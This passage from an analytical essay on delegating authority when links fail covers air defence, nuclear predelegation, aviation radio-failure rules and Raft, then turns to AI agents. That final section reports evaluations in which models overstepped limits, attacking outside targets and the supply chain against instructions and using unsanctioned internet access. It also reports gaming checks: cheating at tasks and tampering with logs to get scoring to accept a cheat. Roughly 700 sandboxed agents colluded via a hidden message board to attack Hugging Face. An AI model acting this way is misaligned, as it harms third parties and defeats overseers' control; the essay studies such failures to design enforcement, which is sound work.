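Widening a fleet's rights when it loses contact would let a jammer cause an action at a time and place he chooses. If he jammed the fleet over a town, it could attack whoever happened to be there, acting with wider rights and poorer information, and its owner would be responsible. Narrowing the fleet's rights has a risk too, because a jammer could prevent an action and so create a sanctuary for himself. That risk is the better one to accept where a mistaken action would kill people and a missed one would mean an hour's delay.

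In some cases inaction kills people. A ship under missile attack can't wait for a link to return. The strong form allows for such cases, provided the right to act exists before the link fails. Directive 3000.09 treats local defence this way. Both versions let weapons under an operator's supervision select and engage certain targets to stop an attack that is too fast or too large for people to handle, and the 2023 version limits the targets to equipment, not people. The weapon already has that right while its operator is watching. Jamming can end the supervision, but it doesn't give the weapon any new right.

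A standing right to treat the marked strip in sector C would do the same for the village if it also required a sensor to confirm that the track was empty. While the link works, an officer can watch the approach and call off the treatment. The right stays the same when the link fails, so if the landowner jams it with his transmitter, he only removes the officer's ability to watch and intervene.

The remaining rights are those that an authority would never hand over while it could still act, but would want someone to use if it were destroyed. If the authority grants such a right permanently, it gives up the decision it most wants to keep. If it never grants the right, an enemy can remove the threat of a response by destroying the authority. The strong form has a real drawback for these rights, and some armed forces have chosen not to follow it in nuclear command and air defence.

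## Arrangements that give a silent node more authority

Some armed forces and aviation authorities have long broken the strong form of the disconnection rule by giving a node additional rights when it loses contact. An air-defence crew that loses contact with its headquarters may decide when to fire. A pilot whose radio fails may climb to an altitude that no controller has cleared, and the commander of a British missile submarine may open a letter that would otherwise stay unopened.

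### The case for acting on silence

If silence always reduces a node's authority, an enemy can disable a whole force with one strike on its headquarters, without harming its aircraft or crews. Hostage and Broadwell expect that if the air operations centre drops out and no lower control centre takes over, combat aircraft will quickly lose the initiative and slowly become isolated units trying to defend themselves.

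The same reasoning applies to deterrence. Suppose an enemy values an unanswered attack at 10, and a reply would cost him 100. If *p* is the probability of a reply, the attack is worth

10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*

which is positive only when *p* is below about 9 per cent. If the reply needs an order from a headquarters with a 5 per cent chance of surviving, the attack is worth 4.5 and he may launch it. If the surviving forces may reply without that order, and would do so half the time, the attack is worth −45.

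This argument works only if the enemy knows or guesses that the arrangement exists. President Eisenhower wanted only six or seven commanders to read his instructions on using nuclear weapons without a fresh order, according to Burr (2001), and the public did not learn of them until the early 1980s. A secret arrangement can still make retaliation more likely after an attack.

Emergencies that don't involve an enemy are the other reason to give a silent node more authority. A pilot flying in cloud with an hour of fuel and no radio has to land somewhere and can't wait for a controller to agree where.

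Somebody must therefore be able to act when the authority can't, but that doesn't mean the right to act should begin when contact is lost. Some arrangements are standing emergency powers, which the holder has at all times. Others are conditional grants, which an authority issues in advance to take effect when contact fails. The rest are rules of succession, under which someone takes over an office when its holder is gone.

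### Powers that exist before the silence

US aviation regulations make the pilot in command the final authority on the operation of the aircraft. Under section 91.3, a pilot who faces an emergency that requires immediate action, such as an engine fire, may break the flight rules as far as the emergency requires, and must send a written report afterwards if the FAA asks for one. The pilot has this power whether talking to a controller or flying with no radio, so the rule meets the strong form.

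The U.S. Army's (2020) field manual on air and missile defence treats self-defence in the same way. Commanders at every level must protect their forces from air or missile attack, whatever other restrictions apply. The manual also permanently delegates some engagement decisions to the lowest level, because units that defend against rockets and small drones would have no time to ask for permission. These units already have that authority, so they don't gain any when they lose the link.

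Galey recommends something similar for the air force. In his historical cases, commanders delegated decisions to subordinates before the operation began, so the subordinates already had the authority while the radios were working. Delegating in advance can prevent much of the paralysis that Hostage and Broadwell fear without making silence trigger anything.

A badly informed node can still misuse a standing power. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published the next year, found that the battery's crew mistook the aircraft for a missile aimed at their radar and had about a minute to decide. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a relay through a neighbouring battery and had a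 poor picture of the airspace. The inquiry listed this autonomous operation among the contributing causes. The strong form would not have helped, because the crew would have had the right to defend themselves even with every link working, but better links would have made them less likely to misuse that right.

### Rights that begin when the link fails

Section 91.185 of the US regulations covers aircraft that lose their two-way radio while flying under instrument rules. A pilot who can fly by sight must do so and land as soon as practicable. In cloud, the pilot follows the last assigned route at the highest of the last assigned altitude, the minimum altitude for instrument flight on that stretch, and any altitude the controller has said to expect.

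Suppose a controller clears an aircraft to 5,000 feet and tells the pilot to expect 10,000 feet ten minutes after departure. The pilot must stay at 5,000 feet until the new clearance comes, but if the radio fails, the pilot climbs when the ten minutes are up. Losing contact turns the expected altitude into a permitted one, which breaks the strong form.

This rule deliberately breaches the strong form, but the breach is small and probably worth it. Controllers know the rule too, so they can clear the airspace above, and the pilot can report the failure by setting transponder code 7600. A jammer would gain almost nothing, because he could only move the aircraft to an altitude the controller already had in mind. Clearing every aircraft to climb at a set time "unless told otherwise" would satisfy the strong form, but busy controllers would then have to cancel many of those clearances.

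Air defence raises the stakes. The U.S. Army manual describes centralised control, under which a fire unit must ask before it engages each target, and decentralised control, under which a higher headquarters monitors the unit and steps in by exception. Autonomous operation begins when the unit has lost voice, data and text contact with its higher tactical headquarters. The unit's commander then takes full responsibility for engaging hostile targets, but existing rules of engagement and earlier directives still apply, as does the *weapons control status*, a standing order on how freely units may fire. For a unit that was under centralised control, the change looks like this:

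| Weapons control status | In contact | After losing all contact |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Fire only in self-defence or when ordered | Fire only in self-defence, unless an earlier order applies |
| Tight | Ask before firing at a target identified as hostile | Decide alone whether to fire at such a target |
| Free | Ask before firing at a target not identified as friendly | Decide alone whether to fire at such a target |

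When a unit loses its link, it no longer has to ask before firing, but its status doesn't change. It gains no authority under "hold", but under "tight" or "free" it gains the final decision, which violates the strong form. A unit already under decentralised control could fire without asking, so the link failure only removes the supervisor's chance to object.

The manual contains another safeguard, with a more general purpose. Planners should arrange primary, alternate, contingency and emergency means of communication, and the alternate should not depend on the primary. Since autonomy requires the loss of every channel, one broken radio shouldn't cause it. An OpenFlow switch in fail-standalone mode, which drops its controller's rules when it loses the controller, is much less protected against gaining autonomy through a fault.

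### Nuclear orders written in advance

Eisenhower authorised advance instructions for nuclear use in May 1957, and officials spent at least the next two years drafting them. The recipients included the heads of US forces in Europe and the Atlantic and of Strategic Air Command, which ran the bomber force (National Security Archive, 2001). They could act when events were clearly too urgent for the President to make a specific decision, for example because communications were lost or there was too little time.

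The limits varied with the target. In 1964 McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, summarised the rules then in force, which were essentially Eisenhower's. According to the National Security Archive, commanders could use nuclear weapons without consulting the President against targets such as incoming bombers or submarines about to launch missiles. This resembles a standing power, and part of it predated the 1957 authorisation. *Memorandum From Lay to Gray* dates the approval of atomic weapons for air defence to April 1956.

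After an attack on the United States or its forces abroad, a commander had to make every effort consistent with preserving the command to consult the President or a successor. If the enemy had attacked only forces abroad, the commander could strike the attackers but could not automatically strike the Soviet Union. Burr points out that such an attack did not have to be nuclear, so an American general who was losing a conventional battle in Germany might have used nuclear weapons first. The commander's authority ended as soon as he could reach the President or someone empowered to act in the President's place.

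These conditions meet the weak form because the President approved them. They violate the strong form wherever losing contact would have let a commander act without a decision from Washington that would otherwise have been required.

The orders to individual commanders differ on what a commander may infer from lost communication. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, which instructs Strategic Air Command, allows retaliation only if approved procedures have authenticated a nuclear attack on the United States and communication with the Joint Chiefs of Staff is impossible. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* requires the admiral to try all available means of communication, including some identified beforehand. Once he has established that communication is impossible, he may assume that an attack has occurred.

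In the Atlantic version, a thorough enough silence can substitute for evidence of an attack. Censors have withheld whole pages, which may contain other safeguards. Judging by the released text, the order is the weaker of the two, because anything that silenced every channel, including a natural disaster, would also have met the requirement for evidence of an attack.

Eisenhower worried more about escalation than about losing contact with commanders. At a meeting in December 1958, recorded in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, he asked what a commander would do if a submarine hit an aircraft carrier with two torpedoes. He also cited the 1937 sinking of the American gunboat *Panay* by Japanese aircraft as the kind of incident he did not want turned into a major attack. The instructions therefore excluded minor incidents, and a 1957 draft, *Authorization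 for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)*, reproduced by The President and the Bomb, limited any use to the size and number of weapons necessary.

He also opposed passing the authority further down without his specific approval, but it may have been passed down anyway. An encyclopedia article, *Pre delegation authority*, reports that links between Washington and the Pacific commander, Admiral Felt, regularly failed for part of the day, and that Felt delegated his authority to the next level of command. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied Pacific command procedures as a consultant, makes the same claim in his memoir *The Doomsday Machine*. If this is true, ordinary radio trouble met one of the conditions for nuclear use almost daily, and more people than the President knew of could judge whether the other conditions had been met.

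Nobody outside government can say how much of this survives. In 1998, *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* in the Los Angeles Times cited unnamed sources who said that some elements had survived.

In Britain, the Prime Minister makes the decision in advance. According to Naval Gazing's *Letters of Last Resort* (2026), a new Prime Minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for each Trident missile submarine. The crew opens its letter only if it determines that Britain has been attacked and no orders are coming. An unopened letter is destroyed when the next Prime Minister takes office, so the authority it grants lasts only while its writer is in office.

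Wikipedia's *Letters of last resort* adds that both the Prime Minister and a designated alternative must have died, and that the commander carries out a series of checks first. The historian Peter Hennessy has reported that one check is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. In 1983, commanders of the older Polaris submarines were to open a letter from the fleet's commander-in-chief after an evident nuclear attack or four hours without naval communications. That letter set out the conditions for opening the Prime Minister's letter, which silence alone did not necessarily meet.

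According to an older version of the Wikipedia article, which draws on a BBC documentary, the letters may contain an order to retaliate, an order not to, permission for the commander to use his own judgement, or an instruction to join an allied navy. A letter that forbids retaliation adds nothing to the commander's rights, but one that leaves it to his judgement gives him the whole decision. That is hard to reconcile with a British minister's assurance, reported by the UK Defence Journal, that control remains solely with the Prime Minister.

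Sealing the letter has one advantage over the other conditional grants. A commander who doesn't know whether the letter gives him the right to launch can't be tempted to fall silent to gain it, and an enemy doesn't know what jamming the submarine would set off. But the seal doesn't limit the commander's ability to launch, which he has on every patrol. The UK Defence Journal notes that, with his crew's support, he can launch without any code from the chain of command. Training, law and the rest of the crew restrain him from doing so.

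The Soviet Union built a system for the same problem, *Perimeter*, also known as the Dead Hand, which entered service in the mid-1980s. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from the American analyst Bruce Blair, who described it publicly in 1993; Valery Yarynich, a retired officer of the Soviet missile forces; and David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), which relies partly on Yarynich. In their accounts, the leadership first had to activate the system during a crisis. A few duty officers in a deep bunker then needed both sensor readings of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and a loss of contact with the General Staff. If all three conditions were met, the officers could launch command rockets that would fly across the country broadcasting launch orders to the remaining missiles.

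Yarynich defended Perimeter as a safeguard against a hasty launch. A leader with an uncertain radar warning and a few minutes to decide could switch the system on and wait, knowing that it would still allow retaliation if the attack was real. Unlike deterrence, this benefit doesn't require the enemy to know about the system, but it does require a leader calm enough to rely on it. It is unclear how much choice the duty officers had. Popular accounts often describe Perimeter as fully automatic, and no published Soviet document settles the matter. If the officers were free to refuse, they held a conditional grant of authority, but if they were only there to turn keys once the lights came on, the leaders had already made the decision when they activated the system.

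### The submarine B-59

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers cornered the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. Washington had told Moscow that such charges were a signal to surface, but the Soviet captains later said the message never reached them. B-59 had been out of contact, the air inside was foul and extremely hot, and one of its torpedoes had a nuclear warhead.

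Vadim Orlov, who led a radio interception team on board, later recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, concluded that war might have begun and ordered the crew to ready the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, happened to be aboard and, with the political officer, calmed Savitsky down. The submarine surfaced and went home.

The evidence does not fully support the popular version, in which three officers voted and Arkhipov's refusal saved the world. The main account of the order comes from Orlov, and at least one other captain from the brigade doubted it. Accounts also differ on whose agreement the captain needed, and on whether the most dangerous moment came under water or after surfacing, when American aircraft flew low overhead.

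The captains' orders are in dispute too. The formal rule seems to have required Moscow's permission to use the weapon, but Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the group, remembered a senior admiral telling the captains at the pier that they could use it if an enemy holed their hull. Svetlana Savranskaya compares these recollections in *New Sources on the Role of Soviet Submarines in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2005).

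If Moscow's permission was essential, firing without it would have broken even the weak form. If Ketov remembered correctly, the captains had something closer to a standing power, which depended on damage to the boat, not on loss of contact. In either version, losing contact did not give Savitsky the right to fire. In Orlov's account, it left him to guess whether a war had started, with nobody outside the submarine to correct him.

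### Taking over an office

Eisenhower's instructions refer to a President "or other person empowered to act in his stead", because the office continues after its holder is gone. American law lists the successors but does not let any of them take over just because the President isn't answering. A vice president who believes the President can't act can take over only with the written agreement of a majority of the cabinet, or of another body that Congress names.

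Air-force doctrine applies a looser kind of succession to control functions. Hostage and Broadwell would have airborne control aircraft, such as the E-3, take over work from the air operations centre after a preset time without contact. If contact is lost only briefly, they keep carrying out the current daily tasking order. After a day or so, they can start on orders that staff prepared in advance for the following days. If the isolation lasts for weeks, scattered fighters, tankers and reconnaissance aircraft may combine into a new force. Attempts to restore the link continue throughout.

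This scheme need not increase the total authority in the theatre, since the aircraft does work that the operations centre was doing. But the operations centre may still be running normally and directing everyone else, and then two controllers are sharing one job without knowing it. Mulgund accepts that distributing control in contested conditions raises the risk of unintended consequences when subordinates do not accurately understand the wider mission.

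*Raft*, which Diego Ongaro and John Ousterhout published in 2014, can replace a leader without that risk, at least inside a database. It keeps identical copies of a log on several servers, one of which leads and sends the others regular messages. If a server receives nothing for a short, randomly chosen time, it increases a counter called the *term*, votes for itself and asks the others for votes. Each server votes at most once per term, and only for a candidate whose log is at least as up to date as its own. A candidate needs a majority of all the servers, including any that are unreachable.

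For example, server E leads a group of five servers, A to E, in term 4. The network then splits, with A, B and C on one side and D and E on the other.

| | A, B and C | D and E |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the split | No messages from the leader | E still leads D |
| Next | A starts term 5 and asks for votes | E accepts a new entry and copies it to D |
| Count | Three votes of five | Two copies of five |
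| Result | A becomes leader and can commit entries | E can't commit the entry |
| When the link returns | A continues | E learns of term 5 and steps down; the entry may be overwritten |

If the leader had been A, the larger side would have carried on, and D and E would have kept calling elections without collecting more than two votes. Two leaders can't win the same term because any two majorities of five share at least one server (3 + 3 − 5 = 1), and that server votes only once in each term. If the network breaks into groups of two, two and one, no server can win, and the system stops accepting changes until a majority reconnects.

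In Raft, a node that stops hearing from the leader can start an election, but it needs votes from a majority to take over. Those votes are positive evidence that the majority has moved on and that the old leader can no longer commit anything. The majority is Raft's authority plane, so A is still in contact with the authority when it takes over, while E is not. Read this way, Raft meets the strong form. The E-3 does not, because it relies on elapsed time alone.

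The seven fire drones could use the same method to replace a crashed coordinator if four of them were in contact. The winner would take over the coordinator's grant, with the same sectors, the same end time and whatever loads remained. It could not gain the right to drop in sector C this way, because the fire authority has no vote in the election and the fleet can't vote on its behalf. Raft also assumes that servers may crash or fall silent but never send false messages, so it would fail if a captured drone voted twice.

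### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Type | What silence adds | Weak form | Strong form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's emergency authority | Standing power | Nothing | Meets | Meets |
| Self-defence against air attack | Standing power | Nothing | Meets | Meets |
| Flying on after radio failure | Conditional grant | A climb that the controller had only forecast | Meets | Breaks |
| Autonomous air defence | Conditional grant | The final decision to fire, if a higher level had kept it | Meets | Breaks in that case |
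| Eisenhower's instructions | Conditional grant | Nuclear use without a fresh decision | Meets | Breaks, except for some defensive uses |
| Letters of last resort | Conditional grant | Whatever the letter permits | Meets | Breaks, unless the letter forbids a launch |
| Perimeter | Conditional grant | Launch of the command rockets | Meets, if leaders activated it | Breaks |
| E-3 takes over control | Succession | The operations centre's control functions | Meets | Breaks |
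| Majority election in Raft | Succession | An election, which may fail | Meets | Meets |

None of these arrangements, as designed, breaks the weak form. The doubtful cases are B-59 and Felt's delegations, where people disagree about what the authority had approved. The strong form is broken more often, but both a climb to 10,000 feet and a nuclear launch break it, so a reviewer can use a breach to decide where to look but can't judge from the breach alone how serious the problem is.

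### What makes a trigger safer

Requiring several signs at once helps most when the signs have different causes. Suppose a command post loses its link for an hour a day, and its blast sensors raise a false alarm once in ten years. If the two are unrelated, one false alarm in 24 falls during an outage, so both conditions are falsely met about once in 240 years. If half of all false alarms come from earthquakes that also cut the cables, that rises to about once in 20 years. Perimeter's third condition, activation by the leadership, helps because an earthquake cannot cause it.

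Evidence that something has happened, such as explosions, votes or an authenticated attack, is also worth more than silence, which a jammer or a broken receiver can produce.

Waiting allows time to discover a mistake. The Tornado inquiry thought that if the Patriot crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. How long a node can wait depends on what it protects. A submarine on patrol can wait four hours or four days because nobody can find it, but a missile battery under attack has only seconds. The case for acting on silence is therefore weakest for the nodes most likely to survive a delay.

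The first acts that a trigger permits should be reversible. The Atlantic orders told the commander to warn crews of manned aircraft that he might recall them before they reached their targets, which he could not do with missiles in flight. Hostage and Broadwell's stages also begin with a reversible step, since a controller who has been silent for an hour only continues with today's orders. A fleet of fire drones might likewise respond to a long silence by moving closer to sector C and filming it, if its grant allows that, while keeping the valves shut.

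Most of these arrangements rely on human judgement as a safeguard, and its record is mixed. If Orlov's account is right, Savitsky's judgement nearly caused a catastrophe that Arkhipov's presence prevented, and Arkhipov was on that submarine largely by chance. A second person with the standing to disagree is a better safeguard than one person's good sense.

### Officers and machines

When these grants work, it is usually because an officer can doubt whether the trigger has really occurred. A submarine commander who has heard nothing for four hours may remember that a storm was forecast or that the aerial has been unreliable all week. A machine can take account of the storm only if somebody gave it the data and a rule for using them. Otherwise, four hours of silence meets the condition, whatever the cause.

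Machines running the same software can also all make the same mistake at once. Eisenhower's six or seven commanders had different temperaments and information, so they probably would not all have misread a badly worded sentence on the same day. If the fleet's software wrongly classifies a jammed channel as the loss of headquarters, all seven aircraft may make that error within the same second.

The Army manual makes the commander of a silent unit fully responsible for what the unit does or fails to do, which gives that officer a reason to hesitate. When a drone goes silent, the person who will have to answer for its actions is cut off from it.

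The machine has some advantages over a human crew. It doesn't suffer from heat and bad air, as the men on B-59 did, and it won't fire out of fear. Engineers can also disconnect its radio ten thousand times in a simulator and count how often it exceeds its authority, while no navy can simulate a nuclear war convincingly enough to learn what a captain would do. However, these tests only show how the machine behaves in the kinds of silence that the engineers thought to simulate.

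Arrangements that need the least judgement carry over best. A drone can follow a radio-failure route as well as a pilot can, and probably more exactly. Majority election was designed for machines. A standing emergency power can carry over if its trigger lies outside the planner's control, as the trigger for the drones' emergency release does. Autonomous air defence carries over much less well because the officer's part is to judge whether a doubtful track is hostile, and the Patriot crew got that judgement wrong even with humans in charge.

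Conditional authority to use nuclear weapons is the arrangement that transfers least well to autonomous systems. Eisenhower accepted it, to the extent he did, because he trusted particular people, and he wanted the deputy secretary of defence to meet the commanders in person to ensure they understood the letter and spirit of the instructions in the same way. According to Yarynich and Hoffman, Soviet designers considered a version of Perimeter with no people in it, but the leadership rejected it.

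## When the executing node is an AI model

The coordinator's planner has so far been a fixed program that picks routes, divides sectors and proposes drops. Suppose the fire authority replaces it with a general AI model that reads instructions in ordinary language, writes and runs its own code, and uses any tool or network connection it can find. When the wind turned at 14:30, the old planner could at most have proposed a drop in sector C, and the enforcement point would have refused it. The new one might come within range of a mobile phone mast and e-mail a neighbouring county to ask for its drones. If the county then dropped retardant in sector C, where the fire authority had not allowed it, the check on the fleet's own valves would not stop the drop.

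### What a general model changes

An engineer can list every command a fixed program can send and add a check before each one, but a general model may find routes that nobody listed. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in, and told AI models to take control of part of it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The models devised their own methods, though a router fault gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended.

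Breaking in was the assigned task, so the result measures ability and doesn't show whether the model would respect limits. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards and put no human defenders on the network. Still, anyone who lists forbidden routes should expect a model like this to find one the list omits. The enforcement point therefore has to block everything the grant doesn't list, including e-mail on the fire fleet.

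Ordinary language causes a different problem because it can leave the scope of a task unclear. If a hospital asks a model to test its booking system for weaknesses, the model has to work out whether the software's supplier is also a permitted target. When the only statement of scope is a sentence in the model's instructions, the model's interpretation of that sentence determines what is permitted as well as which permitted action to take.

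The model receives orders, web pages and other agents' messages all as text. A conventional controller can reject a message of the wrong type, but a language model may follow an instruction it finds in a document or receives from another agent. It then becomes a confused deputy, using its own rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. It may also start other agents to share the work, and each needs its own, narrower grant. Its supplier can update it, or it can save new instructions in its memory, without any change to its account name or credentials. The grant may then cover an agent that no longer behaves like the one somebody approved.

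*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* adds that employers can tolerate broad permissions for staff because supervision, professional duties and the risk of dismissal also restrain them. Engineers can turn some of these restraints into software, such as a second approval for large payments. They have no straightforward substitute for an employee who is able and allowed to make a payment but holds back because something about it looks wrong.

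### Agents outside their scope in 2026

In September 2026 AISI published results from simulated tests it had run on GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release. Each test gave the model a cybersecurity exercise with a stated target and measured how often it acted against anyone else. The most serious outcome was a completed supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people rely on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. When AISI gave stricter instructions that limited the exercise to named systems inside the test environment, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack on outside targets.

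These percentages don't estimate how often the models would do this in ordinary use, because AISI used the ten scenarios that most often drew out-of-scope behaviour from GPT-6 Astra (*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, 2026). That choice raises Astra's rate and may exaggerate the gap between the models, since the older ones might have gone out of scope most often in other scenarios. AISI considers the main limitation of its results to be that the models may have behaved differently because they recognised the simulation.

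GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. But permission to use judgement applies to choices within a grant, and the reply named no new target. An enforcement point that accepted only signed grants would have blocked the attack however the model interpreted the reply.

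OpenAI reports the opposite result from its own tests. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. The security company Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's figures, in which Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra 0 per cent. Both sets of results can be right because they come from different tasks. In each set, behaviour changed considerably between versions, but in opposite directions, so a grant of authority written for one version is a poor guide to what its successor should be allowed to do.

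OpenAI then suspended the launch of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* attributes the decision to the risk that safeguards like those AISI had switched off would not be enough for future models.

An earlier incident at AISI involved real people and organisations. AISI intended its agents to attack only a simulated network, but gave them live internet access so that they could download tools. OpenAI notes that nobody explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use that access, which AISI regards as a possible contributing cause. AISI reviewed 122 runs and found 19 out-of-scope actions in ten of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent).

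Anthropic describes four incidents with a similar gap in the instructions. In an outside partner's evaluations, Claude models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. A statement that there is no internet access describes what the model can do, so it gives no guidance on whether the model may use a connection that turns out to work. The people who set up such a test should also explicitly prohibit internet use, and put a check on the connection in case the model ignores the prohibition.

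Better wording would not have prevented every violation. AISI also tested five models on tasks with clear rules and a defined path to the solution, and all five broke the rules in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4.

### Seven hundred agents in agreement

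The largest incident took place in July, during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined it for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents, each supposedly isolated in its own sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), were using an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports more than 70,000 messages on the board.

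Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, writes that the agents found a way to cheat at the exercise within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring software to accept the cheat. Some attempts involved tampering with logs. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI could redact their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted in the report.

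However many agents agreed, their agreement could not authorise the attack. Let *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on be the rights of the individual agents. The most that *n* agents can hold between them is

*R*₁ ∪ *R*₂ ∪ … ∪ *R*ₙ

where the sign ∪ joins sets together. If no agent has the right to enter Hugging Face's systems, that right isn't in the combined set either, whether *n* is 2 or 1,200. Agents that cooperate can share information and divide up work, and may well become able to do things that none could do alone. They gain no rights in the process. The servers in a Raft cluster do hold votes that count, but only because the designers made a majority the source of authority for choosing a leader. Nobody had given the agents at OpenAI a vote on what to attack.

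Among people, agreement is at least some evidence of permission. A new employee who sees twenty colleagues use a side door may reasonably infer that the company allows it, since one of them would probably have heard an objection. This inference is much weaker among copies of one model. If each reader has a one-in-twenty chance of misreading a rule as permission, ten independent readers will all misread it about once in ten trillion cases, while ten copies of the same model, given the same text, might all misread it nearly once in twenty.

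However, about 500 of the 1,200 agents stayed out of the attack. Some may never have read the relevant messages, but the version of the report on the forum LessWrong includes the reasoning of one agent that declined to take part after it concluded that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets.

A fleet or a company can't rely on such refusals. Its agents should treat a peer's message as information unless it comes with a grant that covers the request. The enforcement point still has to check the grant, because a model persuaded by its peers will send the same command as one with a valid order.

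None of these cases tested link loss, because no one compared the same agents with and without contact with a supervisor. AISI's simulations came closest, since an automated reply stood in for an absent person, but the agents still received an answer. A direct test would run each task twice, once with a working channel for approvals and once with that channel cut, and count the actions outside the grant in each run. A higher count in the second run would mean that the model treats silence as permission.

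### Leases under a fixed ceiling

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* offers a design for agents that change after being authorised. Each grant fixes at the start a ceiling *B*, which is the set of effects the agent may never exceed, and the smaller set of rights it may use at first. It also fixes a *transition envelope*, a list of the changes after which the grant stays valid, such as new notes in the agent's memory or an approved update.

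If a change falls outside the envelope, a monitor suspends the grant before the next action, even if the agent's rights are still well within the ceiling. For example, a hospital that approved one company's model might not want the grant to carry over to another company's, however similar the two seem. The task can also change. An agent that has been testing code on its own machine may start publishing it, and its next mistake will then affect other people, even though its model, memory and tools are the same.

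If the grant survives, the agent's rights can still move up or down beneath the ceiling. The monitor accepts any narrower set. A wider or merely different set requires evidence that the grant names, and the monitor then removes whatever lies outside the ceiling:

*P* = *P*(proposed) ∩ *B*

The sign ∩ keeps only what the two sets share. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, an agent can't exceed what its user granted however much it changes. For an action *a*, the core of the proof is a chain:

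Eff(*a*) ⊆ Req(*a*) ⊆ *P* ⊆ *B*

Eff(*a*) is everything the action actually does, and Req(*a*) is the request made for it at the enforcement point. The enforcement point ensures that the request lies within the current rights *P*, and the formula above keeps *P* within *B*. The condition on the left, that the action does no more than was requested, is the most likely to fail.

Suppose an update makes a testing program send its results to a remote server. The agent still asks only to run the tests, which its lease allows. The monitor can refuse if it knows about the update, but otherwise it will approve the request every time. The paper proves that the number of violations then has no limit, even if all the other conditions hold: every effect passes through the monitor, the monitor applies its rules correctly, delegated leases never exceed their parents, and the agent can't alter the monitor.

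The proof also depends on *single-lease attribution*, the rule that each action must be authorized by exactly one lease that covers everything the action does. The fire fleet needs the same rule so that it can't combine its right to drop retardant with its permission to enter sector F. If one lease lets an agent read patients' records and another lets it e-mail suppliers, the check blocks it from e-mailing a record to a supplier.

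The agent could still read the record in one action and write its contents into an ordinary e-mail in another. Each action would be allowed under its own lease, but the record would still get out. The paper acknowledges that its theorem covers individual effects and not the flow of information between them.

An AI agent may manufacture the evidence that would give it wider rights. A limit below the ceiling on its rights is therefore guaranteed only if lifting it requires something the agent can't bring about, such as a person's countersignature. Silence is bad evidence for widening an agent's rights, because an agent with an incentive to cut its communication link can stay silent for as long as it likes.

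The leases limit the number of actions but not the time, so an agent with five actions left could use the last one a week after its link failed. The paper lets designers add a deadline, and they should do so for any node that may lose contact, since a revocation may never reach it. The results so far are mathematical. The paper reports no experiments and gives no general method for setting the ceiling.

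### Rights that follow current evidence

An agent's rights may also need to change even when the agent and its task stay the same. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* gives the example of a trading agent whose owner tested it under certain market conditions. If the market is severely disrupted, the test results are still genuine, but they no longer apply. The design therefore checks whether each piece of evidence is valid and whether it applies to present conditions. Evidence that passes both checks supports claims about the agent, a policy translates those claims into rights, and a ceiling set by the owner limits those rights. After the disruption, the agent might have to trade smaller amounts, get a person's approval or only make recommendations, even though nobody has edited the policy.

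Whenever the agent's rights change, the system increases a counter called the *authority epoch*. Suppose the system approves an order in epoch 41 and queues it. Before the order goes out, the system lowers the trading limit because of new evidence, and the epoch becomes 42. The enforcement point then refuses the order, which must go through the whole approval again. Epochs block outdated approvals much as fencing tokens block a coordinator that has been replaced.

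The counter fails when the enforcement point loses contact. If it lost contact just before the change, it would still have 41 as its latest epoch and would let the order through. The designer can reduce this risk by giving each approval a deadline. The enforcement point could also gather some evidence locally, such as market prices from a direct feed, and use it to lower the limit without a message from the owner.

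The design needs an enforcement point exactly where the order takes effect, and a way to join the last check to the order so that nothing can change between them. The evidence comes from software tests with a simulated broker. These tests covered the loss and recovery of rights and the refusal of outdated orders. The paper's claim that this implementation works is limited to one field.

### Standing delegations

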